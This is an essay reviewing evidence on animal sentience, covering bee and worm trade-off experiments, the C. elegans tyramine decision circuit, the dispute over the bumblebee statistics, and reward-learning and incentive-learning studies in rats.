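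When all four feeders held equally strong sugar, heat reduced the share of feeding at the hot pair from 0.5 to 0.3. Bees tolerated the heat more when the unheated feeders held weaker sugar. They also seemed to choose by colour and position. Bees can't tell how sweet the solution is without tasting it. On their first trip, they landed on a feeder without feeding an average of 2.45 times. By their last trip this had fallen to 1.09, which suggests they had learned where to go.

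The heat matters because bees also make trade-offs that involve nothing harmful. Pattrick, Symington and colleagues (2023), in *Bumblebees negotiate a trade-off between nectar quality and floral biomechanics*, gave bees slippery artificial flowers. The bees chose flowers that were hard to handle or flowers with weaker nectar, depending on which brought in more energy per unit of time. An observer could predict this from energy alone, which makes energy an ultimate currency in Spurrett's sense. But a hot pad doesn't reduce the nectar's energy, so explaining why bees avoided the heat requires a broader scale or an additional rule.

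### The dispute over the bees

The vision scientist Jenny Read and the biologist Vivek Nityananda reanalysed the data in *Motivational trade-offs as evidence for sentience in bees* (2026) and found no support for the original conclusions. Part of the disagreement is about what would count as a flexible trade-off. Both sides look for an interaction, meaning that the effect of heat depends on how good the alternative is. They think it isn't enough for heat to put bees off and sugar to attract them, since a microbe could have fixed responses to both.

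Heat can reduce a bee's share of visits to a good feeder by different amounts even when heat and the quality of the alternative feeder do not interact. Suppose that without heat a bee makes 90% of its visits to the good feeder when the alternative is weak, and 50% when the alternative is equally good. The odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1. If heat always divides the odds by 3, they become 3 to 1 and 1 to 3, or 75% and 25% of visits. The share falls by 15 percentage points in the first case and 25 in the second, although the penalty for heat is the same. To establish an interaction, researchers have to show that the penalty changes with the alternative.

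Gibbons and colleagues found that heat affected the bees' choices more when they had a better alternative. They first reported a P value of 0.039 and later corrected it to 0.033. If heat had the same effect whatever the alternative, a result at least this extreme would occur by chance about 3 times in 100. But the result came from 32 of the 41 bees tested. The researchers excluded the other nine because they hadn't shown they could tell strong sugar from weak before the heating began.

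In their reply, *Reassessment confirms motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumble bees* (2026), Gibbons, Versace and colleagues say that the critics analysed a different model from the one they had used. Their own model allows the effect of heat to differ between bees, while the one Read and Nityananda prefer assumes it is the same for all bees. On a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, their model scores 230 and the critics' scores 314. The interaction also remains significant in their model when they put the nine bees back (P = 0.037), or remove one unusual bee on which the critics' result depended (P = 0.041). In *Revised models still do not show evidence for motivational trade-offs modulating nociception* (2026), Read and Nityananda maintain that there is still no evidence of the trade-off.

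Gibbons and colleagues seem right that the model should allow for differences between bees, since the bees differed a lot in how they responded to heat. But these differences create another problem. Each bee got only one strength of alternative, so the experiment compares bees that had a weak alternative with other bees that had a strong one. It doesn't show how any single bee's tolerance of heat changed with the sugar on offer. According to Brown and Birch, some bees chose the heat at intermediate strengths and others chose the weaker sugar. This could be because each bee had its own limit, as with the ten rats.

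A common currency also doesn't have to produce the interaction. In Cabanac's theory, the animal adds up the pleasures and subtracts the displeasures. A bee that subtracted the same amount for heat every time would be using a common currency, but it might show no interaction. An interaction would therefore be evidence of flexibility, but its absence wouldn't count against claim 3.

A small follow-up tested memory more directly. The researchers trained ten bees, some with a 10% sugar alternative to the hot feeders and some with a 40% one, and then offered them unheated feeders containing only water, in the same colours and positions. The bees still avoided the previously hot feeders when both options had held equally strong sugar, and preferred them when they had held the stronger sugar. They can't have been responding to heat or sugar during the test, because neither was present.

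The follow-up test's design is stronger than its statistical evidence. Gibbons and colleagues report that the bees' choices didn't differ significantly from their choices when heat and sugar were present, but with ten bees in two groups, even a large difference could easily fail to reach significance. In the 10% group, the difference from the original experiment was fairly close to significant (P = 0.07). The test is worth repeating with more bees, preferably in another laboratory.

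### Seven ways to make a trade-off

If all these results hold up, several different mechanisms could be producing the animals' trade-offs. Brown and Birch list seven, four of which involve sentience. The table applies them to the mouse at its burrow.

| Mechanism | How the mouse would decide | Sentience? |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious deliberation | It considers its hunger, cold and fear, along with whatever else it knows, in an explicit decision. | Yes |
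| Automatic affective competition | It feels, remembers or imagines several good and bad things at once, and their strengths on a common scale settle what it does. | Yes |
| Attention capture | Hunger, cold and fear compete before any of them is conscious. The mouse feels only the winner, which drives it to act. | Yes |
| Affectively learned habits | Pleasant and unpleasant nights in the past have given it a habit. It need not feel anything when it acts on the habit. | Yes, during learning |
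| Unconscious capture | Unfelt states suppress one another until one controls the legs. | No |
| Unconsciously learned habits | An unfelt reward signal has given it a habit. | No |
| Fixed decision rule | It follows an inherited rule, as the parasitoid wasp does. | No |

Cabanac's theory is the second of these. The third also involves feeling, but it would give his theory little support, because the mouse finishes the comparison before it feels anything. Such a mouse would be sentient and would make sensible trade-offs, but its feelings wouldn't be the currency. So even an experiment that proved sentience might not establish claim 4, that the currency is felt.

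The bee experiments provide the best evidence against a fixed decision rule. No bee could have inherited the information that yellow feeders are hot, especially since the hot feeders were pink for other bees. The crab experiments make such a rule unlikely, since it would have to cover many combinations of shell features, including kinds of shell the crab hasn't met before. The rat experiments are weaker evidence against it, because rats and their ancestors have presumably always had to deal with cold and sweetness, so selection could have built in a response to each.

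The crabs are more useful than the bees for ruling out learned habits, because a crab from the sea has presumably had no chance to learn a habit for dealing with electric shocks in its shell. Each bee made 5 to 10 trips under each condition, which may be enough to form a habit of going to one colour, and a bee with that habit would go there even if the feeder held only water. The follow-up with bees therefore can't exclude habit. Nor can the two results be combined to rule out both rules and habits, because they come from different animals, and a bee may not work like a crab.

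Unconscious capture is the hardest to exclude. The rats' smooth surface counts against a version in which the winning state shuts out the others completely, but partial suppression could produce an equally smooth surface. In the crabs, the shock could push towards leaving while the good shell and the smell of the predator pushed towards staying, without the crabs feeling any of it. Even nematode worms, with 302 neurons, make simple trade-offs through circuits of roughly this kind. The bees chose where to land before they met the heat, which rules out a version in which heat they were sensing at that moment put them off. But an unfelt memory of the heat could have done so.

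An animal's choices alone are unlikely to show whether the mechanism behind them is felt, because several felt mechanisms have unfelt counterparts that could produce the same behaviour. For example, a habit trained by pleasure could look the same as one trained by an unfelt reward signal, and so could attention capture and unconscious capture. Brown and Birch's list also leaves out an animal that works like the chess program, with an unfelt common scale. They say the list is incomplete and that the mechanisms may work together.

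Brown and Birch conclude that trade-offs aren't strong evidence of sentience on their own at present, but can add to a case that also rests on other evidence. Trade-offs do refute the old idea that insects are reflex machines, because they show that some insects evaluate their options centrally. A sceptic can fairly reply that this is the wrong sort of central processing, since the human brain also combines a great deal of information without any experience, for example when the cerebellum controls posture. Brown and Birch think a trade-off is better evidence when the animal represents things in the world around it, combines several senses or information from different times, and makes fast central decisions that take over as the stimulus gets stronger. They find some of these features in the rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees, and none in the nematodes.

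*Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025), a review of research on crows and their relatives, rates trade-offs more highly than Brown and Birch do, calling them perhaps the strongest line of evidence about how rich an animal's good and bad experiences are. This doesn't quite contradict Brown and Birch, because the question of how rich an animal's feelings are arises only if it has some. On whether it has any, their lower estimate seems right.

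Some people with damage to the visual part of the brain can respond to things they report not seeing, a condition called blindsight. Such cases help to show which visual tasks need conscious experience. Brown and Birch know of no comparable work on trade-offs. It is unclear whether a person could trade pain against reward just as well without feeling either, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way to separate felt affective states from unfelt ones, if people have unfelt ones at all. Nor does anyone know whether the species that make trade-offs also pass other proposed tests of sentience, such as learning to connect two events with a gap between them.

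## How much can an animal do without feeling?

According to claim 1, animals could detect damage, learn, remember and combine information before anything felt good or bad to them. Those animals' nervous systems haven't survived, so the evidence has to come from living animals with simple nervous systems.

*Aplysia* is a large sea slug with a small internal shell that gives it little or no protection. When a predator bites it, it pulls in the bitten part, squirts ink and other unpleasant chemicals at the attacker, and crawls away. *Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods* (Walters, 2018) describes the nociceptors that trigger these responses. They fire only when something harmful happens, and they respond best to a sharp poke or pinch and hardly at all to a light brush. Leeches, frogs, mice and monkeys have nociceptors with much the same properties.

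The slug also becomes more sensitive after an injury, as people do around a cut, which biologists call sensitisation. A single electric shock makes *Aplysia* withdraw more strongly from later touches for hours, and several shocks spread over hours or days can do so for weeks. The effect is strongest near the injury. Sensitisation seems useful, at least in squid. When researchers blocked squid's nociceptors during an injury, predatory fish later killed more of the injured squid.

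This looks a lot like soreness, but part of it can happen without the slug. Researchers can grow its nociceptors in a dish with the motor neurons that make it withdraw, then add serotonin, a chemical the slug's body releases when something harms it. After repeated doses, the connections between the cells stay stronger for a day or longer. Few people would think the dish was in pain. So neurons can keep a record of an injury, and respond more strongly because of it, without an animal there to feel anything. This doesn't show that an intact slug feels nothing, since some of the same chemical pathways contribute to persistent pain in mammals.

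In habituation, an animal responds less and less to something harmless that keeps happening. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long, habituates to gentle touch and harmless smells. An animal that responds less to harmless signals and more to harmful ones is already giving some signals priority over others, which is a very simple kind of valuation.

The worm can also learn to associate one thing with another. *The Conscious Nematode* (Becerra, Calixto and Orio, 2023) describes how worms learn to avoid bacteria that make them ill, even if the taste had attracted them. Worms normally move towards salt, but after at least 15 minutes of salt without food they strongly avoid it. The avoidance lasts less than five minutes. Worms have not managed trace conditioning, which is learning to connect two events separated by a gap in time.

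Jellyfish and sea anemones are cnidarians, animals with nets of neurons but no central brain. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka noted that every animal known to learn by association had a brain. In 2023, however, Jan Bielecki and colleagues reported that box jellyfish learned to keep away from bars in their tank after bumping into them. Ginsburg and Jablonka had also speculated that the constant activity of a nerve net might give a jellyfish a kind of "white-noise sensation" that carries no information about the world and perhaps has no valence.

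### From living animals to ancestors

None of these animals is an ancestor of the mouse. The worm's lineage has been evolving for as long as the mouse's and may have lost some abilities and gained others. But if distant relatives share an ability, their common ancestor may have had it too. Molluscs, arthropods and the group that includes mice last shared an ancestor about 550 million years ago, and all three have nociceptors and sensitisation.

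They might also have evolved these abilities separately, because animals in all three groups have always had to deal with injury. According to Walters, the molecules behind sensitisation studied in *Aplysia* and in fruit flies are largely different, which suggests separate evolution, but both sets overlap extensively with those in mammals, which suggests a shared inheritance. The groups may have inherited a common set of molecular parts and evolved different ways of combining them.

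This method is much harder to use for feeling, because nobody knows which living animals feel. *Neurobiological emergentism* (2025) classes both *C. elegans* and *Aplysia* as "presentient", a stage it dates to about 570 million years ago, and contrasts their nervous systems with the far more complex and hierarchical ones of sentient animals. If that is right, the worm is a good model of a pre-sentient ancestor. But the classification can't be independent evidence for claim 1, because someone who thinks simple nervous systems can support feeling would reject it. Berg, for example, thinks learning is a felt process, and could say that the worm feels something whenever it learns.

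Living animals can show how little machinery an ability needs. *C. elegans* is especially useful for this, because biologists have mapped the connections between its 302 neurons.

### A worm at a barrier

Ghosh, Sanders and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Architecture of Hunger-Dependent Multisensory Decision Making in C. elegans*, tested whether worms would risk danger to reach food. They drew a ring of concentrated fructose, 1 centimetre across, on a plate of agar jelly. Concentrated sugar can kill a worm by drawing water out of it. Outside the ring they put two small drops of diacetyl, which smells like food to a worm. They placed ten worms in the middle and counted how many had left the ring after 15 minutes.

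With a moderately strong ring and no smell, about 30% of the worms left. With the smell, 80% did, though it didn't make mutants that couldn't detect diacetyl any more likely to leave. When the researchers made the fructose one and a half times as concentrated, almost no worms left, even with the smell. Fifteen minutes without food didn't change this, but after an hour about half the worms crossed the stronger ring, and after five hours still more did. So the worm's behaviour depends on the danger, the prospect of food and its need for food, much as the mouse's does at its burrow. Worms make a similar trade-off when the barrier contains copper, which is toxic to them.

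The circuit behind this starts with two pairs of sensory neurons, AWA, which detect diacetyl, and ASH, which detect fructose. Through other neurons, diacetyl makes a third pair, RIM, less active, and fructose makes it more active. When RIM is more active, the worm is more likely to back up and turn round.

When RIM is active enough, it releases a chemical called tyramine, which spreads to the ASH neurons and makes them more sensitive to fructose. The ASH neurons then excite RIM even more. In a fed worm, this loop amplifies the threat signal. Hunger seems to make RIM less active, so the loop doesn't start.

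Ghosh and colleagues built a computer model in which RIM adds up its inputs, giving each a different weight, and releases tyramine only above a threshold. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that RIM's activity is twice the ASH signal minus the AWA signal, and that the threshold is 3. A fed worm near the ring has an ASH signal of 5 and an AWA signal of 6, so RIM's activity is 10 − 6 = 4, and it releases tyramine. The tyramine raises the ASH signal to 7, RIM's activity rises to 14 − 6 = 8, and the worm probably turns back. If an hour without food lowers RIM's activity by 2, RIM starts at 2 instead of 4. It then releases no tyramine, and the worm is more likely to keep going. A stronger smell, with an AWA signal of 8 instead of 6, would have the same effect in a fed worm. In this simple model, food odour, danger and hunger can be weighed against each other because they all change RIM's activity.

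The evidence for the loop comes from breaking it at different points. Mutant worms that couldn't make tyramine, or lacked the right receptor for it, often crossed the strong ring to reach the smell. When there was no smell, the ring held them as well as it held normal worms, so they could still detect the danger. Restoring the receptor in the ASH neurons made the worms that had lacked it as cautious as normal ones.

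The researchers could also make worms behave as if they were hungry or fed. When they silenced RIM in fed worms, about half crossed the strong ring, and an hour without food then made no further difference. When they put tyramine on the plate, worms that had gone hungry for an hour behaved like fed ones. The loop therefore seems to explain the whole effect of an hour's hunger, but it can't explain the effect of five hours, because five hours without food also made worms without the receptor bolder, through a mechanism nobody had identified.

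Signals about smell and danger also meet outside RIM. *GABAergic motor neurons bias locomotor decision-making in C. elegans* (2020) reports recordings from AVA, a neuron that drives backward movement. Glycerol, which is dangerous to worms for the same reason as fructose, excited AVA less when the surrounding liquid contained diacetyl. This effect took a different route, through motor neurons that inhibit AVA. The worm may therefore combine the two signals several times between its nose and its muscles, with no single neuron holding the final total.

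Worms also take food and infection into account. In *Serotonergic Signaling Governs Caenorhabditis elegans Sensory Response to Conflicting Chemosensory Stimuli* (2025), hungry worms avoided a repellent pheromone less when researchers mixed it with food extract, and the effect depended on the extract's strength. *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling* (2026) reports that a gut infection can override the effect of hunger.

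### Does the circuit leave anything for feeling to do?

Zalucki, Brown and Key (2023), in *What if worms were sentient?*, studied a similar trade-off involving octanol, a chemical whose smell worms avoid. A worm with plenty of food stops quickly when it detects octanol, backs up a little and then goes forward again to feed. A hungry worm takes longer to stop, but then backs up further and leaves in a new direction.

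They assumed, for the sake of argument, that trade-offs like this require feeling. The neurons that produce the trade-off should then be the ones that produce the feeling. They looked for neurons without which the behaviour fails, and for neurons that can trigger it when researchers switch them on. They identified five types. ASH detects the octanol, another sensory neuron, AWC, responds to food odours, and three further types, including RIM and AVA, combine the signals and start the reversal.

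This circuit has several layers and some feedback, but so do circuits in the human spinal cord, the retina and the first visual area of the cortex. Zalucki and colleagues argue that none of these human circuits is necessary or sufficient for experience. Electrical stimulation of the optic nerve can make people see something without involving the retina, and stimulation of the cortex can give a paralysed person a sense of where their body is. They think that if such circuits work without experience in humans, the worm's circuit probably does too, so trade-offs aren't sufficient evidence of sentience.

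They acknowledge that nobody had tested how silencing or activating RIM or AVA changes a worm's response to octanol, so they inferred the role of these neurons from other experiments. Worms can also make long reversals without RIM. The actual circuit may be somewhat different, but it is unlikely to be much more complicated, so these gaps aren't the main problem with the argument.

The comparison with humans is a bigger problem. Zalucki and colleagues rightly object that a feeling could cause a behaviour in humans without causing the same behaviour in worms. By the same reasoning, a type of circuit could work without experience in humans but with it in worms. The human spinal cord sends signals to a brain that processes them much further, whereas the worm's circuit is part of the most central processing the worm has. Zalucki and colleagues reply to a related point by citing monkeys that went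 blind when researchers removed large parts of the cortex beyond the visual areas. Evidently the visual areas alone weren't enough for sight. But a monkey's visual areas evolved to work with the rest of its cortex, and the worm's circuit didn't evolve to work with a cortex at all.

Zalucki and colleagues also ask what is left for experience to explain once the circuit explains the behaviour. For the worm, there may be nothing left. *Quining qualia again. Ten reasons* (2026) agrees that explanations of the worm's behaviour don't require a private feeling of saltiness or heat, but warns against concluding that the worm has no experience. The warning seems right, because the same reasoning would otherwise apply to people. Biologists can already explain part of a mouse's search for food by hormones and neurons in the hypothalamus, and they may one day explain human hunger in the same way. That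 wouldn't show that people don't feel hungry. If a feeling is a kind of brain activity, as many scientists think, an explanation in terms of neurons might include the feeling without mentioning it.

In a commentary on Birch's criteria for sentience, the neurogeneticist Björn Brembs writes that once we know the circuit, the worm's trade-off between hunger and drying out comes down to "a single inhibitory synapse". That is too simple for the ring experiment, because the tyramine reaches ASH without a synapse from RIM and makes ASH more sensitive. Brembs's second example is courting fruit flies. As courtship goes on, rising dopamine activity gradually suppresses the neurons that detect threats. The fly's response to a threat fades, which makes the fly seem to decide that mating is worth the risk.

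Similarly, the hungry worm may be less aware of the danger (if it is aware of anything) rather than more willing to accept it, because without the tyramine loop its ASH neurons respond less to the same fructose. But this applies only to the effect of hunger. The smell and the fructose still push RIM in opposite directions, and the result depends on how strong each one is. That is a kind of weighing, even though the parts are simple, just as a calculator still adds when we know how its transistors work.

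Brembs also warns that every behavioural test of sentience will eventually fail if a behaviour stops counting as evidence once someone finds the neurons behind it. The animals that biologists understand best would then seem the least sentient.

### The case for a conscious worm

The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine reaches the same conclusion as Zalucki and colleagues with a shorter argument. In 2020, she argued that the worm's nervous system is too simple for consciousness, so tests that the worm passes must be flawed (reported in Weir, *What It's Like To Be A Worm*, 2026). According to Zalucki and colleagues, the worm meets five of the eight criteria in a framework that led researchers to think some crabs and lobsters are very likely sentient.

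One can also draw the opposite conclusion, that the tests are fine and the worm is sentient. Brown and Birch think it would be wrong to drop a test just because *C. elegans* passes it, since we can't assume that worms aren't sentient. Faunalytics' *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?* describes a more radical proposal to assume that all animals are conscious and build a theory on that. This would avoid testing only the animals that people already care about, but it would mean assuming that claim 1 is false of every animal alive today, at least if consciousness includes valence.

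Becerra and colleagues make the most detailed case for taking worm consciousness seriously. They find that the worm meets two of six criteria from the scientific literature. Its nervous system changes as a whole between sleep and waking, with about three quarters of the neurons that are active in waking falling silent during sleep. It also combines information from several senses. They think it may meet two other criteria, a flexible way of evaluating things and some sense of its own body. It isn't known whether the worm has selective attention or mental states that are about things in the world.

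Some of the evidence for the two criteria the worm meets is weak. Becerra and colleagues cite a positive value of phi, which one theory of consciousness uses to measure how much information a system holds as a whole beyond what its parts hold. But the researchers who calculated it used a six-part model of 277 of the worm's neurons. On that theory, any system with feedback also has a phi above zero, so a positive value hardly distinguishes the worm from many simple machines. Sleep is weak evidence too, because an animal's neural activity could differ greatly between sleep and waking without the animal experiencing either.

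Zalucki and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that some reasons for denying that worms are conscious set too high a standard. One common reason is that worms have no map of their surroundings and search for food by crawling and turning partly at random. Fruit fly larvae search in much the same way, yet fruit flies are conscious according to several theories. They add that worms can learn which way to turn in a T-shaped maze and still turn that way after the food cues are gone. So worms may know more about their surroundings than critics thought, and it isn't clear that an animal needs such knowledge to have an experience.

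Even a conscious worm might not be sentient. Becerra and colleagues are looking for minimal consciousness, which might be as meaningless as the jellyfish's white noise. The question for claim 1 is whether the fructose feels bad to the worm or the diacetyl feels good. The closest criterion is flexible evaluation, which gets only a "perhaps". Worms can change how they respond to salt or carbon dioxide, but Becerra and colleagues found no evidence of emotional reactions or of lasting changes in how worms value a stimulus.

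The worm is therefore weak evidence for claim 1. It shows that a very simple nervous system is enough for nociception, learning and integration, so an ancestor could have had all three. This makes it plausible that they came before feeling, but only if feeling needs something more.

### Cabanac's problem and Alonso's

Cabanac thought that sentience began in the common ancestors of mammals, birds and reptiles, where it made trade-offs possible. The worm is a problem for this theory whether or not it feels anything. If it does, sentience is probably much older than Cabanac thought, unless it evolved more than once. If it doesn't, animals can make trade-offs without sentience. Weir suggests that the worm may be the "final straw" for the theory, which crabs and bees had already called into question.

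Cabanac could weaken his claim and argue that the worm's circuit may be a small piece of the network of reflexes that, in his view, feeling made unnecessary. The circuit handles a few conflicts that worms have faced for millions of years, such as reaching food versus avoiding drying out. An animal with many more conflicts might still do better by weighing them on one felt scale. Brown and Birch similarly suggest that richer trade-offs may work differently from the worm's. But under this weaker claim, feeling is only one way to make trade-offs, so a trade-off is a sign of feeling only if simple circuits can't produce it.

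The worm is consistent with Alonso's version, which includes claim 1. He would expect a worm to learn and make trade-offs without feeling anything. If the worm turned out to be sentient, that would count against his version, because one of the simplest animals with these abilities would then have feeling too.

The worm is a problem for Alonso because it also seems to value signals. In the computer model, RIM puts danger and food odour on one scale and adjusts the result for hunger. If the worm feels nothing, a small common currency can exist without feeling, and an ancestor could have had one too. In that case, Alonso can't claim that feeling was needed to value signals, and has to explain what feeling added to valuation.

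He could point out that RIM's scale covers very little. It affects whether the worm goes forward or back, and natural selection probably set most of its exchange rates. The mouse has to value things its ancestors never met, including a log it last visited two nights ago. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the slow build-up of tyramine gives the worm a kind of memory, because it keeps ASH sensitive to a danger for several minutes. But that memory reflects how threatening the last few minutes have been, not the value of any particular place. If feeling helped animals to do more than the worm can, it must have been able to change the value of things they could no longer sense.

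## How could feeling put a value on memories?

Any pleasure the wood mouse got from the beech nuts ended two nights ago, but the mouse has to decide tonight whether to go back to the log. Alonso's hypothesis therefore has to explain how a brief feeling can affect a choice days later. Either the mouse stores something about how good the nuts were, or remembering them makes it feel something again.

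### A value in a single number

Reward learning takes the first route. In a simple rule for it, V becomes V + a(r − V), where V is the reward the animal expects and r is the reward it gets. The difference, r − V, is the prediction error, which is positive when the reward is larger than expected and negative when it is smaller. The learning rate, a, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far one experience moves the expectation.

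Suppose the nuts give a reward of 10, the learning rate is 0.2 and the mouse starts with no expectations, so V is 0. After the first visit V is 0 + 0.2 × (10 − 0) = 2. After the second it is 2 + 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 3.6, and after the third it is 3.6 + 0.2 × (10 − 3.6) = 4.88. Each visit closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so V climbs towards 10 in smaller and smaller steps. If the log is bare on the fourth visit, r is 0 and V drops to about 3.9.

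The mouse doesn't have to remember each visit, because one number sums them all up. But the number doesn't record what the reward was or what state the mouse was in when it got it. Suppose the mouse was hungry on those three visits, and tonight it is full but thirsty. Dry nuts are now worth nothing to it, yet V is still 4.88. The rule lowers V only if the mouse keeps going back and being disappointed, and three such visits would bring it down only to about 2.5.

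Real animals make similar mistakes. *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* describes experiments in which starlings, pigeons, fish and grasshoppers learned about one food source when they needed food more and another when they needed it less. In one of these studies, whose data appear in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, the animals later preferred the option they had learned about when hungry, whether or not they were hungry when they chose. If a meal gives a reward of 10 to a hungry animal and 4 to a well-fed one, the stored values will differ even when the meals are the same.

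This would make sense if food tastes better to a hungry animal and the pleasure sets the stored value. But r could also be an unfelt signal that hunger strengthens, or hunger could speed up learning. *Hungry for Knowledge* reports that hunger improves smell learning in the nematode *C. elegans* and that the chemical octopamine is involved. If hunger doubled the mouse's learning rate to 0.4, its first visit to the log would bring V to 4 instead of 2, even if the nuts tasted the same.

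One way to fix the mistake is to adjust the stored value for the animal's present needs. If the mouse multiplied V by its hunger on a scale from 0 to 1, the log would be worth 4.88 to a starving mouse and nothing to a full one. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* similarly separates the value an animal has learned for a cue from the cue's power to attract the animal later. *Implementing Goal-Directed Foraging Decisions of a Simpler Nervous System in Simulation* describes a simulated predator, Cyberslug, that combines hunger with what it has learned about its prey. Cyberslug avoids noxious prey when moderately hungry but eats it when very hungry. It presumably feels nothing, so taking need into account when using memories doesn't always require feeling.

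But the mouse can only multiply by the right need if it knows that the log offers food rather than water. So it has to store what the reward is as well as how good it is, and brains seem to store the two separately. According to *Amygdala-cortical collaboration in reward learning and decision making*, when researchers inactivate one pathway from the amygdala to the orbitofrontal cortex, animals can still use a cue to tell which reward is coming, but not what that reward is currently worth.

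The mouse could also store how hungry it was when it ate the nuts. In *Constructive anthropomorphism*, Arbilly and Lotem (2017) recommend starting from a human ability or emotional state, looking for the smallest set of mechanisms that could explain it, and asking when those mechanisms would have helped an animal. Applied to hunger, this approach suggests that having a need is different from representing it. A chemical signal could make a mouse eat more without leaving any trace in memory. For the mouse to remember that it was starving when it found the nuts, its brain has to represent hunger in a form that it can link to the log, as it links the smell of the wood. The mouse could then take into account that almost anything would have seemed good that night. In people, feeling hungry might be part of how the brain represents the need, but a label in memory could also represent it without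 being felt. The starlings either had no such label or didn't use it enough.

### Rats that had to taste it again

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine think feeling connects bodily needs to stored values. In a chapter of Kringelbach and Berridge's *Pleasures of the Brain* (2010), they trace the idea to a holiday Dickinson took in Sicily. One hot afternoon in Palermo he ate his first watermelon, which was delicious. That evening he drank too much red wine and was very sick. A couple of days later he was thirsty again and went back to the market for more watermelon, but it now disgusted him. People and rats that fall ill after tasting a new flavour tend to develop an aversion to it. The wine was familiar to Dickinson, so he had developed an aversion to the watermelon instead, and he didn't know this when he went back for more.

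He and Balleine repeated the episode with rats. Thirsty rats learned in a single session to press a lever for sugar water, which they had never tasted before, and the experimenters then made them mildly ill with an injection. When the rats got the lever back, it no longer delivered anything, so they could rely only on their memory of the sugar water. They pressed the lever as readily as if they had never been ill. A second group was treated the same way but also tasted the sugar water in a separate cage before the test. These rats showed little interest in the lever.

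If the learning rule stores only a value for pressing the lever, it can't easily explain the second group. Pressing the lever had never given these rats anything nasty, so that value should have stayed high. They must have known that the lever produced sugar water, and they must have lowered the value of the sugar water when they tasted it again.

Hunger works in much the same way. In a 1992 experiment by Balleine, rats learned to press a lever for a new food, some while hungry and others while well fed. When the experimenters switched the rats to the other state, the rats' pressing didn't change unless they had already eaten the food in that state. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) describes rats that learned two actions while hungry, one for food pellets and the other for liquid sugar. When the rats were made thirsty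 instead of hungry, they worked harder for the liquid only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. Researchers have found the same need for direct experience when the reward is warmth or sex. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* reports this kind of learning, called incentive learning, in mice too, though some groups contained only five animals.

A need can sometimes change a rat's behavior without the rat having to taste something first. Rats normally grimace at very salty water, but if they are short of sodium, they accept it the first time they try it. Burton and Balleine also mention that if thirsty rats learn to connect cues with salty water, those cues can motivate them later when they need sodium. Here the need seems to directly change how strongly a memory motivates the rat, as in the multiplication rule.

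After long practice, rats keep pressing a lever even when they no longer want what it delivers. Temporarily inactivating the infralimbic cortex, a small region at the front of the brain, makes these rats sensitive to the outcome's value again. This suggests that the rats still had their knowledge of the outcome but had been pressing out of habit. Incentive learning therefore applies mainly to actions that depend on what the animal expects to get.

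### Feeling as a connection

To explain these results, Dickinson and Balleine propose that two systems control a rat's behaviour. One consists of reflexes and habits and responds directly to bodily states such as thirst and illness. The other chooses actions by representing their outcomes and how desirable those outcomes are, but it has no direct access to the body's needs. When a rat tastes the sugar water again, it feels sick at the same time. On this theory, that feeling leads the second system to value sugar water less.

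If so, preventing the nausea should prevent the change in value. Balleine, Dickinson and a colleague gave some of the rats ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug, before they tasted the sugar water again. These rats later pressed the lever more than rats that had tasted the sugar water without the drug. In another experiment, well-fed rats ate a food while on midazolam, which strengthens rats' positive facial reactions to tastes. They later pressed a lever more for that food than rats that had eaten it without the drug.

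The anti-nausea drug had no effect when rats got it just before the lever test rather than before the tasting. If they had avoided pressing because the thought of sugar water made them feel sick again, the drug should have made them press more. Dickinson and Balleine conclude that the stored values are "affect free", meaning that a feeling sets them but the animal can use them later without feeling anything. They contrast this with Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, according to which people and animals decide partly by re-experiencing bodily feelings connected with each option. The test can't rule out other unpleasant feelings about the sugar water, because the drug only blocks nausea. Dickinson and Balleine also allow that cues in the test chamber could sometimes bring a feeling back.

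Cabanac thought animals compare their options by how they feel. On Dickinson and Balleine's theory, feeling sets the value of the nuts when the mouse eats them, and the mouse at the burrow later compares stored values that it doesn't have to feel. This fits Alonso's idea that feeling puts a value on memories, but it limits claim 4, that the currency is felt, because there would be two currencies, one felt and one unfelt, with an exchange between them. Dickinson and Balleine also suggest, much as claim 1 does, that a simple, unconscious kind of learning came first, and that feeling evolved along with the ability to choose actions for their expected outcomes. They call this account a just-so story, though, and the rat experiments can't confirm it.

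The experiments are good evidence that something has to happen during tasting, but weaker evidence that it has to be a feeling. A rat could store a separate value for each food in each bodily state. If it had eaten pellets only when hungry, it would have no value for pellets when full, so it would use the hungry value until it ate them when full. *On the origin of the reward function* describes incentive learning in roughly these terms, as learning which states make an outcome desirable. The drug results also fit this explanation, since ondansetron could block an unfelt sickness signal and midazolam could strengthen an unfelt reward signal.

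Dickinson and Balleine accept that an unconscious connection was possible. A factory's control system, for example, can use a sensor to turn the pressure in a vessel into a number. But they think evolution happened to use feeling instead. They argue that if Dickinson hadn't felt or cared about the disgust, he would probably still be looking for watermelon on hot days. However, he couldn't tell by introspection whether the feeling changed his desire or only accompanied a brain process that did. Calling the process emotional doesn't settle this either. *Animal emotion*, a review of definitions, includes one that defines an emotion as a state that lets changes in a reward's value control learned actions. By that definition, rats whose learned actions are controlled in this way have emotions, whether or not they feel them.

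### Imagining the nuts

*On Valence* (Carruthers, 2023) gives valence a larger part at the moment of choice. On this account, an animal making a decision imagines or remembers where each option would lead. Its brain appraises each outcome and produces some amount of positive or negative valence. The animal usually picks the option with the most positive valence, unless that conflicts with a goal it already has. The valence represents the outcome's value without using concepts, just as people and many animals can see that one heap is bigger than another without counting.

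When the mouse imagines the log, the appraisal might produce 6 units of positive valence for the nuts and 8 of negative for the weasel. If the mouse went anyway, survived and found the nuts worth 8, the error of 2 would raise the value it stores for them. In the learning rule, V would be the valence it expected and r the valence it got. Carruthers thinks other animals can plan like this too, since some birds plan several steps ahead even when they can't see everything they will need.

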